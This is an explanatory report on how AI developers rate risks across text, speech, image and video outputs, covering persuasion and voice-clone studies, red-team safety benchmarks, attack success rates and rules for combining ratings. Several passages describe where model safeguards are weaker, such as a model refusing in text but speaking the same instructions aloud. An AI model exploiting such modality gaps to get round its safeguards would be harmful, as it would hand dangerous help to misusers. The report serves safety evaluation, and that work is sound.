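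OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 pictures and found that it caught violations and avoided false alarms about as well as the company's text filters. The policy carried over to pictures, but only after OpenAI had adapted and tested it on them.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI measured capability more directly. It took biology and cybersecurity questions from its tests of language models and told the generator to draw its reasoning and final answer in an image. Graders marked only the answer. Neither version reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the High-level protections for biology as a precaution. The method could also compare a single model's text and image answers, because it uses the same questions and marking scheme for both.

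### Video

Zhu and colleagues found that most work on guardrails, which are separate models that check content for harm, covers text and images. Guardrails for audio and video are often simple classifiers that label content safe or unsafe and take little account of context. Zhu and colleagues trained their own guardrails on more than 210,000 examples covering text, images, video and audio, and report leading results in all four.

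Their success suggests that part of the problem is a shortage of suitable training examples, which developers could fix. But even a good video guardrail can block a harmful clip only if the developer includes it in the product, and it doesn't make the video generator itself refuse anything.

Turning on a camera can also change which model a person is talking to. ChatGPT is due to replace its older voice settings with its Live voice on December 11, 2026, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026) reports that video and screen sharing will rely on Advanced Voice for now. In the July tests, Advanced Voice responded safely to 74% of the real prompts about illicit behaviour, and GPT-Live-1 to 97%. The test was biased against the older model, but someone who asks a question with the camera on may still get weaker refusals than someone who asks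 it by voice alone.

Image generators are starting to produce short animations. OpenAI's Images 2.6, released in November 2026, can make GIFs. Each frame of an animation might be acceptable while the sequence breaks the rules, so a filter tested only on still images would need new tests before anyone relied on it for video.

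## Does the same content do more harm when it is spoken or shown?

A model's risk ratings could differ between modalities even if its safeguards worked equally well in all of them, because people may react differently to content they hear or see than to the same content in writing. The channel effect is the change in harm when the same content reaches people in another modality. For instance, a scammer's story might fool more people over the phone than by email.

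A developer that has tested only a model's text has to estimate how speaking the same content changes its harm before deciding whether the text rating also applies to the model's speech. A developer that measures how the model's speech affects listeners doesn't need a separate estimate, because the measurement already includes that change.

### How to isolate the channel effect

An experimenter can test the effect of modality by randomly assigning people to receive the same content in different modalities, such as text or speech. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if listeners change their minds more than readers do, the modality is the likely cause.

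The content is easy to hold fixed in an advertisement but hard to hold fixed in a conversation, because a chatbot composes each reply anew and usually says less aloud than it would write. Any difference in persuasiveness between a voice chatbot and a text chatbot therefore reflects both the channel and the different words.

Suppose a written conversation with an AI moves people's opinions by 8 points and a spoken one moves them by 5. Researchers then give a third group the transcript of the spoken conversation, which moves opinions by 4 points. The same words moved opinions 1 point more when heard than when read, so the channel effect is +1. But the voice chatbot was still less persuasive overall, because its words were less persuasive in writing than the text chatbot's (4 points against 8). This design is imperfect because reading someone else's conversation is not the same as having one.

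GPT-4o's low persuasion rating for voice is not evidence that speech is a weak means of persuasion. OpenAI compared the model's speech with human speech. If speaking makes people and AI more persuasive in the same proportion, that comparison would not show the increase.

### Political videos and their transcripts

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest clean test, which did not involve AI. In two experiments, Americans saw a random selection of persuasive messages. For each message, participants were randomly assigned to watch a short video, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or receive nothing. The first experiment used professionally made political advertisements, and the second used popular YouTube clips about COVID-19.

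The researchers asked people whether they believed the event in the message had really happened, for example that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for free public college. They asked separately whether people agreed with the message, in this case that public college should be free. The table gives the results in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

| | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
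|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,266 | 3,343 |
| Messages | 48 | 24 |
| Video against text: belief that the event happened | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Video against text: agreement with the message | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| Video against text: willingness to share it | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Text against nothing: agreement with the message | +0.07 | +0.14 |

An effect of 0.26 SD moves an average person to about the 60th percentile, while an effect of 0.08 SD moves them to about the 53rd. Video thus made people noticeably more likely to believe that something had happened, but changed their opinions much less. Across the 72 messages, the largest effect on opinion was smaller than the smallest effect on belief.

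The 0.08 SD difference between video and text can fairly be called "minimal", but the transcripts hardly persuaded anyone either. Reading a political advertisement moved opinions by 0.07 SD compared with seeing nothing, so watching it moved them by about 0.15 SD. For the COVID-19 clips, reading moved opinions by 0.14 SD and watching by about 0.25 SD. Video would therefore win over few additional people, even though it was roughly twice as persuasive as its script. A developer needs to choose between the absolute and the relative difference before turning the result into a rating.

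Wittenberg and colleagues think their experiments probably exaggerate the advantage of video, because transcripts are dull to read and a good article on the same subject might persuade more. But the experiments could instead understate it, because they presented people with the video and the transcript, and outside a survey many would watch a clip but never open an article.

Modality may also matter less than the setting. For example, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversations were more persuasive than static messages, even though both were text. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation with an AI assistant moved opinions by 0.36 SD, more than three times the extra effect of video on opinions. But eight weeks of covert persuasion would have changed the vote on a universal basic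 income by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that easily includes zero.

### AI with a voice or a face

Hardly anyone has run the equivalent experiment on AI speech, and *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence comparing voice with text as sparse. In its experiment with 616 people in Britain, most participants talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. When the researchers told the model to hold one of these positions, without telling it to persuade anyone, opinions moved towards that position. The shifts were larger in the pro-feminist direction.

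This shows AI speech can change opinions, but the experiment had no text group, so it can't show whether writing would have changed them more. Frantzi and colleagues also limited each reply to 125 tokens, or somewhat under 100 words. That is about a third the length of the written replies in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that AI persuaded people more than a control conversation did, in both text and audio. But the reported tests compare each group with the control, not audio with text. The audio group also had only 24 people, who could read a transcript as they talked.

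The best recent comparison concerns shopping rather than politics. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to one of four talking avatars, a text chatbot or no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, imitations of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. Before and after the conversation, participants chose between the products in four pairs, where one product in each pair had less packaging.

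The fairest comparison is between the avatar of an unnamed woman and the text chatbot, because both used the same facts and similar neutral instructions. After adjusting for starting scores, people who spoke with the avatar chose an average of 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than those who used the chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). The chatbot had no measurable effect compared with no conversation. The avatar's advantage over the chatbot on environmental attitudes was small and not statistically significant.

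The product choices were hypothetical. The generic avatar's effect may also have been short-lived. About half of the participants returned two months later, and only those who had talked with the whale avatar still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the group that had no conversation. The follow-up was too small to rule out a modest lasting effect from the other avatars.

The avatar also added a face, a synthetic voice and the act of speaking all at once, so nobody can tell which of these mattered. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes software that lets researchers separate some of them. It animates an avatar from the sound of a commercial voice assistant, and an experimenter can show the avatar to some people and hide it from others without changing the assistant's voice or how it generates answers.

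Other studies give little reason to expect a large advantage for voice. In *Future You* (2025), people talked with an AI version of their future selves through text, voice or an avatar. Their hope scores rose by 0.33 points with text and by 0.37 with either voice or an avatar, and the study found no advantage for any modality. In *The sound of persuasion*, AI agents tried to change the political views of 4,300 people in phone conversations. All the agents used the same prompt, and using a male or female voice made no overall difference.

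People may even trust voices and avatars less than text. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found this pattern, particularly in healthcare, but the finding rests on two papers from one institution that share four authors. Another study in the review found that a physical body increased trust in more casual settings. The channel effect could therefore be positive for a companion app and negative for a medical one.

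### Loneliness and dependence

Voice could also do harm without persuading anyone, because people may grow attached to a chatbot that sounds warm and spend less time with friends. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

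The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), withdraws that conclusion and reports no significant effect of modality or conversation type on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they had.

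The link with heavy use may not be causal. People decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The comparison between modalities doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned the modality at random. It also captures an indirect risk, because if a pleasant voice had led people to talk longer and become lonelier as a result, the voice groups should have done worse overall.

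Still, the experiment could have missed a small effect. With about 327 people in each modality, a simple comparison between two modalities would usually detect a difference of 0.22 SD, but it would miss a difference of 0.1 SD about three times in four. Adjusting for people's starting scores would improve these odds. The experiment also lasted only four weeks, which is short for a friendship. The voice versions had different instructions from the text version, which changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of modality.

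The result is a reason not to rate a voice model higher for emotional dependence just because it speaks. It is weaker evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours a day over several years.

### Harms that depend on one modality

Some harms barely exist in text, which makes it hard to hold the content fixed when comparing text with speech or images. If a criminal phones a woman in her son's voice to ask for money, the danger comes less from the words than from the voice, which seems to prove that her son is calling. A text message making the same request would not provide that apparent proof.

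Listeners are bad at detecting cloned voices. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports a series of listening tests in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50% if half the recordings were fake.

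A detection rate of 60% gives very little protection. Suppose listeners also mistake 40% of genuine voices for AI, and one call in a hundred is fake. Of the calls that sounded fake, 98.5% would be genuine, so people would soon learn to ignore their suspicions.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested whether cloned voices can seem more human than real ones, as researchers had reported for AI-generated faces. They found that cloned voices sounded realistic but not more human than real voices. Both studies date from 2025, and cloning has probably improved since then.

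Laboratory results may not match what happens on a real call. A mother knows her son's voice far better than a volunteer knows a stranger's, which should help her recognize a fake. But she may be frightened, the line may be poor, and nobody has asked her to listen for one. The most useful experiment would deliver the same script by text message, in an ordinary synthetic voice and in a cloned voice, and count how many people comply with each version. None of the listening tests measured compliance, so they show that the voice is convincing but not how much money a scammer would make by using it.

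Sexual images of real people mainly harm the person in the picture rather than the viewer. A fake image can humiliate someone even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so better detection would solve only part of the problem. An abuser can also write a sexual story about a real person, but a story doesn't show the person's face on a naked body, and nobody could mistake it for a photograph. Researchers can't ethically run a randomised trial of this harm, so a developer has to rely on victims' accounts and its own judgement. The lack of an experiment would be a bad reason to leave the rating low.

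Realistic footage of events that never happened is closer to what Wittenberg and colleagues tested. Their participants were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they saw it on video, and for a fabricated riot or confession, that belief is the harm. But the study used real clips, and AI footage might be less convincing if it contains visible mistakes, or more convincing if its maker can stage what the audience already suspects.

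Evidence about persuasion can therefore be misleading about deception. A fake video of a politician taking a bribe can deceive viewers without a good argument. OpenAI's 2023 framework put deception and political persuasion in the same category, but using video appears to make more than twice as much difference to whether people believe an event happened as it does to their opinions. A developer that tested only whether videos change opinions would underrate the risk of deception.

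### Higher, lower or unknown

The table compares the harm from speech and pictures with the harm from the same content in text. Each entry covers only the effect of the channel, not how well a model uses it, so a model that produces poor speech could still deserve a lower risk rating for voice than for text.

| Harm | Speech | Images or video |
|---|---|---|
| Changing political opinions | unknown | slightly higher for video |
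| Making people believe in a false event | unknown | higher for video |
| Impersonating a particular person | higher | probably higher |
| Sexual content about a real person | unknown | higher |
| Loneliness and emotional dependence | no difference found | unknown |
| Writing code for a cyberattack | probably lower | probably lower |
| Help with biological weapons | unknown | unknown |

For political opinions, even the small advantage video had over text in the 2021 experiments could raise a model's video rating to medium if its text scored just below that threshold. A developer shouldn't infer a speech rating from the text rating, because speech could be more or less persuasive. Hearing an argument may make it more convincing, but a spoken conversation has room for fewer arguments, and no experiment has yet shown which effect is larger.

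Cyberattacks are different because code acts on a computer, not on an audience. A program does the same damage whether the attacker read it on a screen or heard it from a voice assistant. Speech probably makes the attacker's work harder, since they have to type out what they hear and one wrong bracket can stop a program from running. A picture of code is less of an obstacle because the attacker can copy the text out of it, but it has no obvious advantage over text. The same reasoning applies to help with AI research, which also consists largely of code.

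However, attackers often get into a network by tricking an employee, and a cloned voice could help them persuade a help desk to reset a password. A developer that counts such calls as cyberattacks should rate voice output higher for that part of the category, even though it adds nothing to the malicious code.

In biology, the channel could affect how well a person carries out instructions. A voice could guide someone whose hands are busy, and a diagram might explain an arrangement of equipment better than a paragraph, but exact quantities are easier to check in writing. Researchers could study these differences safely by giving beginners the same instructions for a harmless laboratory procedure in writing, aloud or as labelled pictures, and counting how many complete it.

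## How much of a difference between ratings comes from the tests?

A model may be more dangerous in one modality than another because its safeguards are weaker there or because people react more strongly to the output. But its ratings can also differ because testers measured the modalities differently. This is often hard to rule out because developers publish few details about their tests.

### A text test read aloud

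Developers have many written safety tests and far fewer spoken ones, so OpenAI used a speech synthesiser to convert its written tests to audio for GPT-4o, then scored transcripts of the spoken replies.

The method is cheap, and it puts nearly the same requests to the model in both modalities. But each step loses something:

| Step | What the test can miss |
|---|---|
| Choosing requests to read aloud | formulas, code, and text that depends on symbols or spacing |
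| Reading them in a synthetic voice | users' tone and accents, background noise, people talking over each other |
| Scoring only the transcript | the model's tone, sound effects, background sounds, a reply in the wrong voice |

OpenAI listed most of these limits itself, and it checked separately for accents and wrong voices. It also warned that the synthesiser might cause what looks like a mistake by GPT-4o. If the synthesiser garbled the name of a chemical, GPT-4o might give a useless answer, which the grader would count as safe.

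The model's tone of voice could affect how persuasive it is. OpenAI's outside testers got GPT-4o to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories, and worried that these would do more harm when spoken, especially if someone told the model to speak with emotion. A test that scores only the transcript would rate a flat reading and a passionate one the same.

Sound is difficult to score automatically. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a test of voice systems, found that AI judges agreed less with human listeners on qualities such as sound quality and whether a voice still belonged to the same speaker. It relies mainly on human ratings for these qualities, which makes large tests expensive.

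How much synthetic speech distorts test results seems to depend on the task. *Synthetic Twins* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, cites research in which 21% to 34% of the failures on synthetic speech did not occur with human speech. It also cites evidence that systems can be almost perfect on synthetic recordings and poor on real ones. But *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) compared a synthetic voice with recordings by three people of 100 school mathematics questions and found little difference. GPT-4o-Mini-Audio-Preview answered 95% correctly with the synthetic voice and an average of 95.7% with the human ones. A synthesiser can probably imitate someone clearly reading a simple question better than it can imitate a frightened or drunk caller.

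The evidence on accents is also mixed. OpenAI found no difference in GPT-4o's safety behaviour across 27 voices. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models and found that the severity of unsafe answers varied with the speaker's accent and emotion, even when the words were the same. Its main safety test used a single neutral American voice, which makes the results easier to interpret but less representative of real callers.

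### Changing the question along with the answer

A modality rating concerns the model's output, but reading a text test aloud also changes the input. If a model gives more unsafe answers in the spoken version, it may have trouble recognizing dangerous requests when they are spoken, or it may be less careful when it speaks. The total score can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistants of the kind found in smart glasses on 2,902 harmful requests, each a short video with a spoken question. Six models answered the same 2,902 requests once in text and once in speech, and the researchers transcribed the speech before scoring it.

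For five of the six models, the share of unsafe answers differed by less than one percentage point between text and speech. The exception, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, gave unsafe answers 66.2% of the time in text and 72.9% in speech. Han and colleagues suggest that the way a model produces sound may explain such gaps. Three of the models with almost no gap use a separate speech module, while Baichuan-Omni-1.5 generates audio more directly.

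In these tests, switching the output from text to speech usually made little difference to whether a model helped with a harmful request. A developer that reports a large gap should check whether the spoken input caused it.

### When misunderstanding looks like safety

A model that mishears a request for bomb-making instructions as a request for a bath-bomb recipe will give a harmless answer. Most graders check only for harmful help, so they score this answer the same as a deliberate refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes the same problem in tests across languages, where a "non-harmful" label can cover refusals, misunderstandings and unusable text. Poor speech or image recognition can therefore make a model's risk rating for speech or images too low.

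*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by scoring only the requests that the model understood. The researchers converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, including text, speech, images and video. For each one, they also asked the model a harmless question about what it had seen or heard. Five language models compared its answer with the original request and voted on whether the tested model had understood, and people reviewed the three-to-two votes. In a sample of 500 responses, the language models' verdicts on understanding matched human reviewers' verdicts 94.2% of the time.

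The researchers then calculate a conditional attack success rate:

**C-ASR = harmful answers to understood requests ÷ all understood requests**

In this invented example, the formula reverses the order of the two modalities:

| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 100 |
| Requests understood | 100 | 60 |
| Harmful answers | 20 | 15 |
| Harmful answers, share of all requests | 20% | 15% |
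| C-ASR | 20% | 25% |

Speech looks safer if the grader counts every request, but only because the model failed to make out 40 of them. The 15% rate, which includes those 40, describes how the model behaves now. The 25% rate leaves them out, so it is a better measure of the model's safeguards and a better guide to what could happen when users repeat themselves or the next version hears better.

Pan and colleagues also calculate a conditional refusal rate, C-RR, which is the share of understood requests that the model refuses. They combine the two rates into one score from 0 to 1:

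**Safety-score = (1 − C-ASR) × (1 + 0.5 × C-RR) ÷ 1.5**

If the model in the example refused 70 of the text requests and 36 of the 60 spoken requests it understood, it would score 0.72 for text and 0.65 for speech. But a model that never refused and answered every request harmlessly would score 0.67, which is below the example model's text score even though that model gave harmful answers to a fifth of the text requests. C-ASR is therefore better for comparing harm, particularly now that developers train models to give safe answers instead of simply refusing.

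The choice of what counts as a safe response can change a rating a lot. Aloufi and colleagues also scored only requests the model understood. Phi-4, one of the models they tested, refused about 50% of the harmful ones, answered 40% harmlessly and gave unsafe answers to 10%. A tester could accurately report its safety as 50% if only refusals count as safe, or 90% if harmless answers count too. If one modality's rating uses the first definition and another's uses the second, the gap between them means very little.

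Scoring only understood requests can also make the comparison unfair. If the 60 spoken requests in the example are the simplest ones, the two C-ASRs cover different mixtures of requests. It would be fairer to compare the modalities only on requests that the model understood in both.

Weak understanding can also make a model look more dangerous. A model can hear every word of a request without recognising why the result would be harmful, and so help when it should have refused. Han and colleagues counted a request as understood only if the model identified both the intended action and the harm. By this standard, models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the others. A tester therefore needs to say whether "understood" means hearing the words or recognising the danger.

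### Unequal effort

Elicitation is the work testers do to find out the most a model can do, for instance by trying different prompts, giving it tools or training it further. If testers do less of this for speech than for text, speech will tend to get a lower capability rating.

OpenAI put considerable effort into testing GPT-4o's text capabilities. It trained a research version that answered dangerous biology questions without refusing, and it gave the model ten attempts at each hacking task. OpenAI says it used custom training "where relevant", but it doesn't say how much elicitation went into the voice persuasion study. That study also had a different design from the text study, so readers can't simply assume that the two ratings reflect equal effort.

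The number of attempts alone can create a large gap between scores. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. If testers allowed ten attempts in text and one in speech, this model would score 40% in text and 5% in speech, even if it were equally capable in both.

A model's settings also affect its score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the model card for a voice model, reports that the model scored 95.9% on a test of reasoning about speech when set to think a lot before answering, and 70.5% when set to think as little as possible. Developers want voice products to reply quickly, so they may test them on the faster setting. That is reasonable for judging the product but could badly underestimate what the model can do.

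Smaller tests may also leave out the rare requests that cause trouble. Thresholds change too. In March 2026 Google DeepMind compared its models with "Critical Capability Levels", but its *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (August 2026) refers to "Tracked or Critical" levels. Two cards that both report "not reached" may therefore have used different sets of thresholds.

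### Why "not tested" must not become "low"

A "low" rating should mean that someone looked for a danger and found little of it, while an empty cell means that nobody looked, or at least nobody published the result.

If testers make 100 independent attempts to get harmful help from a model and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3%. After ten failed attempts, they can rule out only rates above about 26%. With no attempts, they can't rule out any rate, even 100%, so they don't know enough to write "low" in the cell.

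Developers sometimes judge a model's risk by reasoning from another model instead of relying on separate tests. Google DeepMind based its severe-risk conclusion for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is more capable and had not reached any critical level. OpenAI skipped tests of AI self-improvement for its GPT-Live voice models because they were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence.

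This reasoning is sound enough for AI research, which depends on general ability and code. It would be much weaker for persuasion or impersonation, where a less intelligent model could be more dangerous because of its convincing voice. Gemini 3.1 Pro produces only text, so tests of its answers can't measure what a voice adds.

A developer that reasons this way should write, for example, "inferred from Gemini 3.1 Pro" in the cell rather than just "low", so that readers can judge the inference. If a cell has neither a test nor an argument behind it, the developer should write "not tested", and anyone who combines the ratings should keep that label in the combined result.

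### Is a two-point gap real?

Even two well-matched tests rarely give identical scores. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio, but OpenAI did not say how many requests it used. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether chance alone could explain the gap.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the calculation. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the testers drew a new set of similar questions. For a score *p* on *n* independent pass-or-fail questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

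With 1,000 requests per modality, the standard error of the difference is √((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) ÷ 1,000), or about 1.06 percentage points. The two-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors, just under the 1.96 that researchers usually require to call a difference statistically significant.

| Requests per modality | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
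|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.9 points | 1.0 | −1.8 to +5.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.9 | −0.1 to +4.1 points |
| 3,000 | 0.6 points | 3.3 | +0.8 to +3.2 points |

The gap could easily be due to chance with 300 requests. Chance is an unlikely explanation with 3,000, but the true difference might still be less than one percentage point. Rounding adds uncertainty, since scores published as 0.95 and 0.93 could be one to three points apart. If OpenAI had required 94% for a "low" rating, text would have passed and audio would have failed, regardless of the number of requests.

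A difference can also be real without being statistically significant. The fall from 88% to 82% on emotional reliance between OpenAI's two voice models was not significant, but if OpenAI applied the usual standard to independent prompts, the test had at most about 270 of them and could easily have missed a real decline.

### A sharper test from the same requests

The table assumes that the text and audio requests are two separate samples. But when testers read a text test aloud, they can compare the results for the spoken and written versions of each request, which removes much of the noise. Some requests are hard for a model to handle safely in any form, and they lower both scores without creating a difference between them.

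Suppose a model gets the same 1,000 requests in text and in audio. It answers 50 unsafely in text and 70 in audio, including 40 that it answers unsafely in both. That leaves 10 answered unsafely only in text and 30 only in audio. If the two modalities were equally safe, the 40 requests answered unsafely in just one of them should split about 20 to 20. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, would happen by chance only about once in 450 times.

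In Miller's terms, the standard error falls from 1.06 points to 0.63, so the same gap is now 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.9. This improvement requires no new tests, because the testers already have the data, but it depends on the same requests tending to cause trouble in both modalities. OpenAI reported only the totals for GPT-4o, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

Testers can also overstate their precision. If they record 50 requests in 20 voices each, they have 1,000 recordings but perhaps little more information than 50 requests would give. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical tests of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the 3,000-request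 example, the gap would shrink from 3.3 standard errors to between 1.3 and 2.0.

*evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing tests of AI models, warns that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Before drawing conclusions from a gap between text and speech scores, a developer could run the text test twice to see whether its scores differ by a similar amount.

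### Checks for a published pair of ratings

If one of these questions is unanswered, both ratings may still be correct, but that is a reason not to attribute the difference between them to the model.

- Did the testers measure the same harm with the same requests and the same scoring rule?
- Did they change only the output, or the input as well?
- Did they score the sound or picture itself, or only a transcript or description?
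- Did they check that the model understood the requests?
- Did both modalities get the same safeguards, settings, number of attempts and thresholds?
- Does each rating come from a test of that modality or from an inference about another model?
- How many independent requests did they use, and is the gap larger than its margin of error?

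## What does each rule for combining ratings assume?

Even if a developer has accurate ratings for text and voice, the overall rating depends on the combining rule, the procedure that turns several ratings into one. Each rule suits a different way for harm to happen, such as a fraudster looking for a model's weakest output or millions of ordinary users occasionally getting a bad answer.

Four rules cover most cases. In the formulas, *r* is a rating or score, *w* is a weight, *p* is the probability of harm through one modality, and *n* is the number of modalities.

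| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Highest rating | max(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>n</sub>) |
| Weighted average | *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*r*<sub>n</sub>, where the weights sum to one |
| Probability of at least one harm | 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × … × (1 − *p*<sub>n</sub>), if the harms are independent |
| Panel judgement | none: a group of people considers the evidence and agrees on a rating |

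Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests in text and 7% in voice, and people make 90% of their requests in text. The overall risk then depends on who is using the model and how:

| Situation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.07 | 5.2% |
| A misuser tries once, in the weaker modality | max(0.05, 0.07) | 7% |
| A misuser tries once in each, and one success is enough | 1 − 0.95 × 0.93 | 11.7% |
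| A misuser needs to succeed in both | 0.05 × 0.07 | 0.35% |

The last two results assume that success in one modality is independent of success in the other.

### When a misuser chooses the modality

Security engineers often analyse threats with an attack tree, a diagram that has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. The attacker needs only one of the branches under an "or" node, but all of the branches under an "and" node. A fraudster who wants someone to transfer money might write an email, phone in a cloned voice or forge a photograph. If each of these could work by itself, they belong under an "or" node, and a sensible fraudster will use the best one.

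The highest-rating rule fits this situation, because a model's refusal to write fraudulent emails doesn't protect someone who gets a fraudulent phone call. Adding speech to a model also can't take away any of a misuser's options, so it shouldn't lower the combined rating. It never does under the highest-rating rule, but it can under a simple average. If a developer codes low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, a text-only model rated high scores 3, but the same model averages only 1.67 once the developer adds speech and images that are both rated low.

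The rule assumes that misusers know which modality is weakest. If they chose between text and voice at random in the example above, they would succeed 6% of the time instead of 7%. Misusers of a public model would probably soon learn which modality is weakest, since anyone can easily try the model and tell others what worked.

The ratings also need to measure what a misuser can achieve overall, which may differ from the success rate per attempt. A fraudster who deceives 1% of 1,000 people by phone has 10 victims, while one who deceives 0.01% of a million people by email has 100. A developer that rated success per attempt would give voice the higher rating, although text fraud would do more damage.

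Neither taking the highest rating nor averaging works for a harm that needs several outputs, so the developer has to test those outputs together. To pass a bank's identity check, for example, a criminal might need both a forged photograph and a cloned voice. If each works half the time, independently of the other, the criminal succeeds 25% of the time, and using the highest single figure, 50%, overstates the risk. Both rules can also understate it. If neither output is useful alone, a developer may correctly rate both low, and the average and the maximum will then be low however dangerous the pair is.

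### The high water mark in US computer security

The US government has long used the highest-rating rule for its own computer systems. The rule comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), an agency separately rates the potential impact of information being leaked (a loss of confidentiality), altered or destroyed (a loss of integrity), or made inaccessible (a loss of availability). Each rating is low, moderate or high. A high impact is severe or catastrophic and may include deaths.

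Most systems hold several types of information, and for each kind of failure the system gets the highest rating of any type it holds. NIST calls this the "high water mark". One of its examples is a system that controls the distribution of electricity to a large military installation:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | not applicable | high | high |
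| Administrative information | low | low | low |
| System, by the formula | low | high | high |
| System, after managers' review | moderate | high | high |

No amount of routine paperwork in the system can lower the high ratings for the sensor data. The managers raised the confidentiality rating above the formula's result, to moderate, because they thought the formula understated the damage from a leak of information about the system itself.

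Agencies apply the rule a second time under NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), known as FIPS 200. A single high rating makes the whole system high-impact, and a system is low-impact only if all three ratings are low. The agency starts with one of three standard sets of security controls, depending on the overall level, and can then tailor it to the system. Tailoring should reduce the cost of protecting the whole system to the level of its most sensitive part.

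NIST uses the highest rating because it holds that one of the three kinds of failure usually leads to the others. An intruder who steals a password, for example, may then alter records or shut the system down.

This reasoning applies to some harms from AI models. If a model refuses to write instructions for a weapon but will say them aloud, anyone can transcribe the speech and get written instructions despite the model's stronger refusals in text. The reasoning applies much less to harms that depend on the form of the output, such as impersonation with a cloned voice.

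### Small risks that add up

Because the highest-rating rule counts only the worst rating, it can pass a model whose modalities are each acceptable but too risky in total.

A developer might accept a probability of up to 2% that its model causes a serious incident within a year. If it estimates the probability as 1.0% through text, 0.8% through speech and 0.8% through images, each modality passes on its own. But if the incidents are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.990 × 0.992 × 0.992, or about 2.6%, which is over the limit.

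Developers rarely know whether such incidents are independent. Without that knowledge, they can still put bounds on the answer:

**max(*p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>n</sub>) ≤ probability of at least one harm ≤ min(1, *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>)**

In this example, the lower bound is 1.0%, which assumes that speech and images cause incidents only in years when text does too. The upper bound is 2.6%, which assumes that no two modalities cause incidents in the same year. For small probabilities, assuming independence gives almost the same result as this worst case, so it isn't a neutral assumption. The true probability is probably lower than both, because one model produces all three outputs and a gap in its safety training could affect them all at once. The bounds alone can't show whether it is below 2%.

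A sum avoids this difficulty if the developer cares about how many incidents occur rather than whether any occur. If each modality causes at most one incident a year, the expected number of incidents a year is 0.010 + 0.008 + 0.008 = 0.026, regardless of how the incidents are related.

The developer could also keep the highest-rating rule and tighten the limit. With three modalities, the probability of at least one harm can't be more than three times the largest single probability. A limit of one-third of 2%, or about 0.67%, for each modality would therefore keep the overall probability at or below 2%. All three modalities in the example would exceed this limit, which may be stricter than necessary if their incidents mostly coincide.

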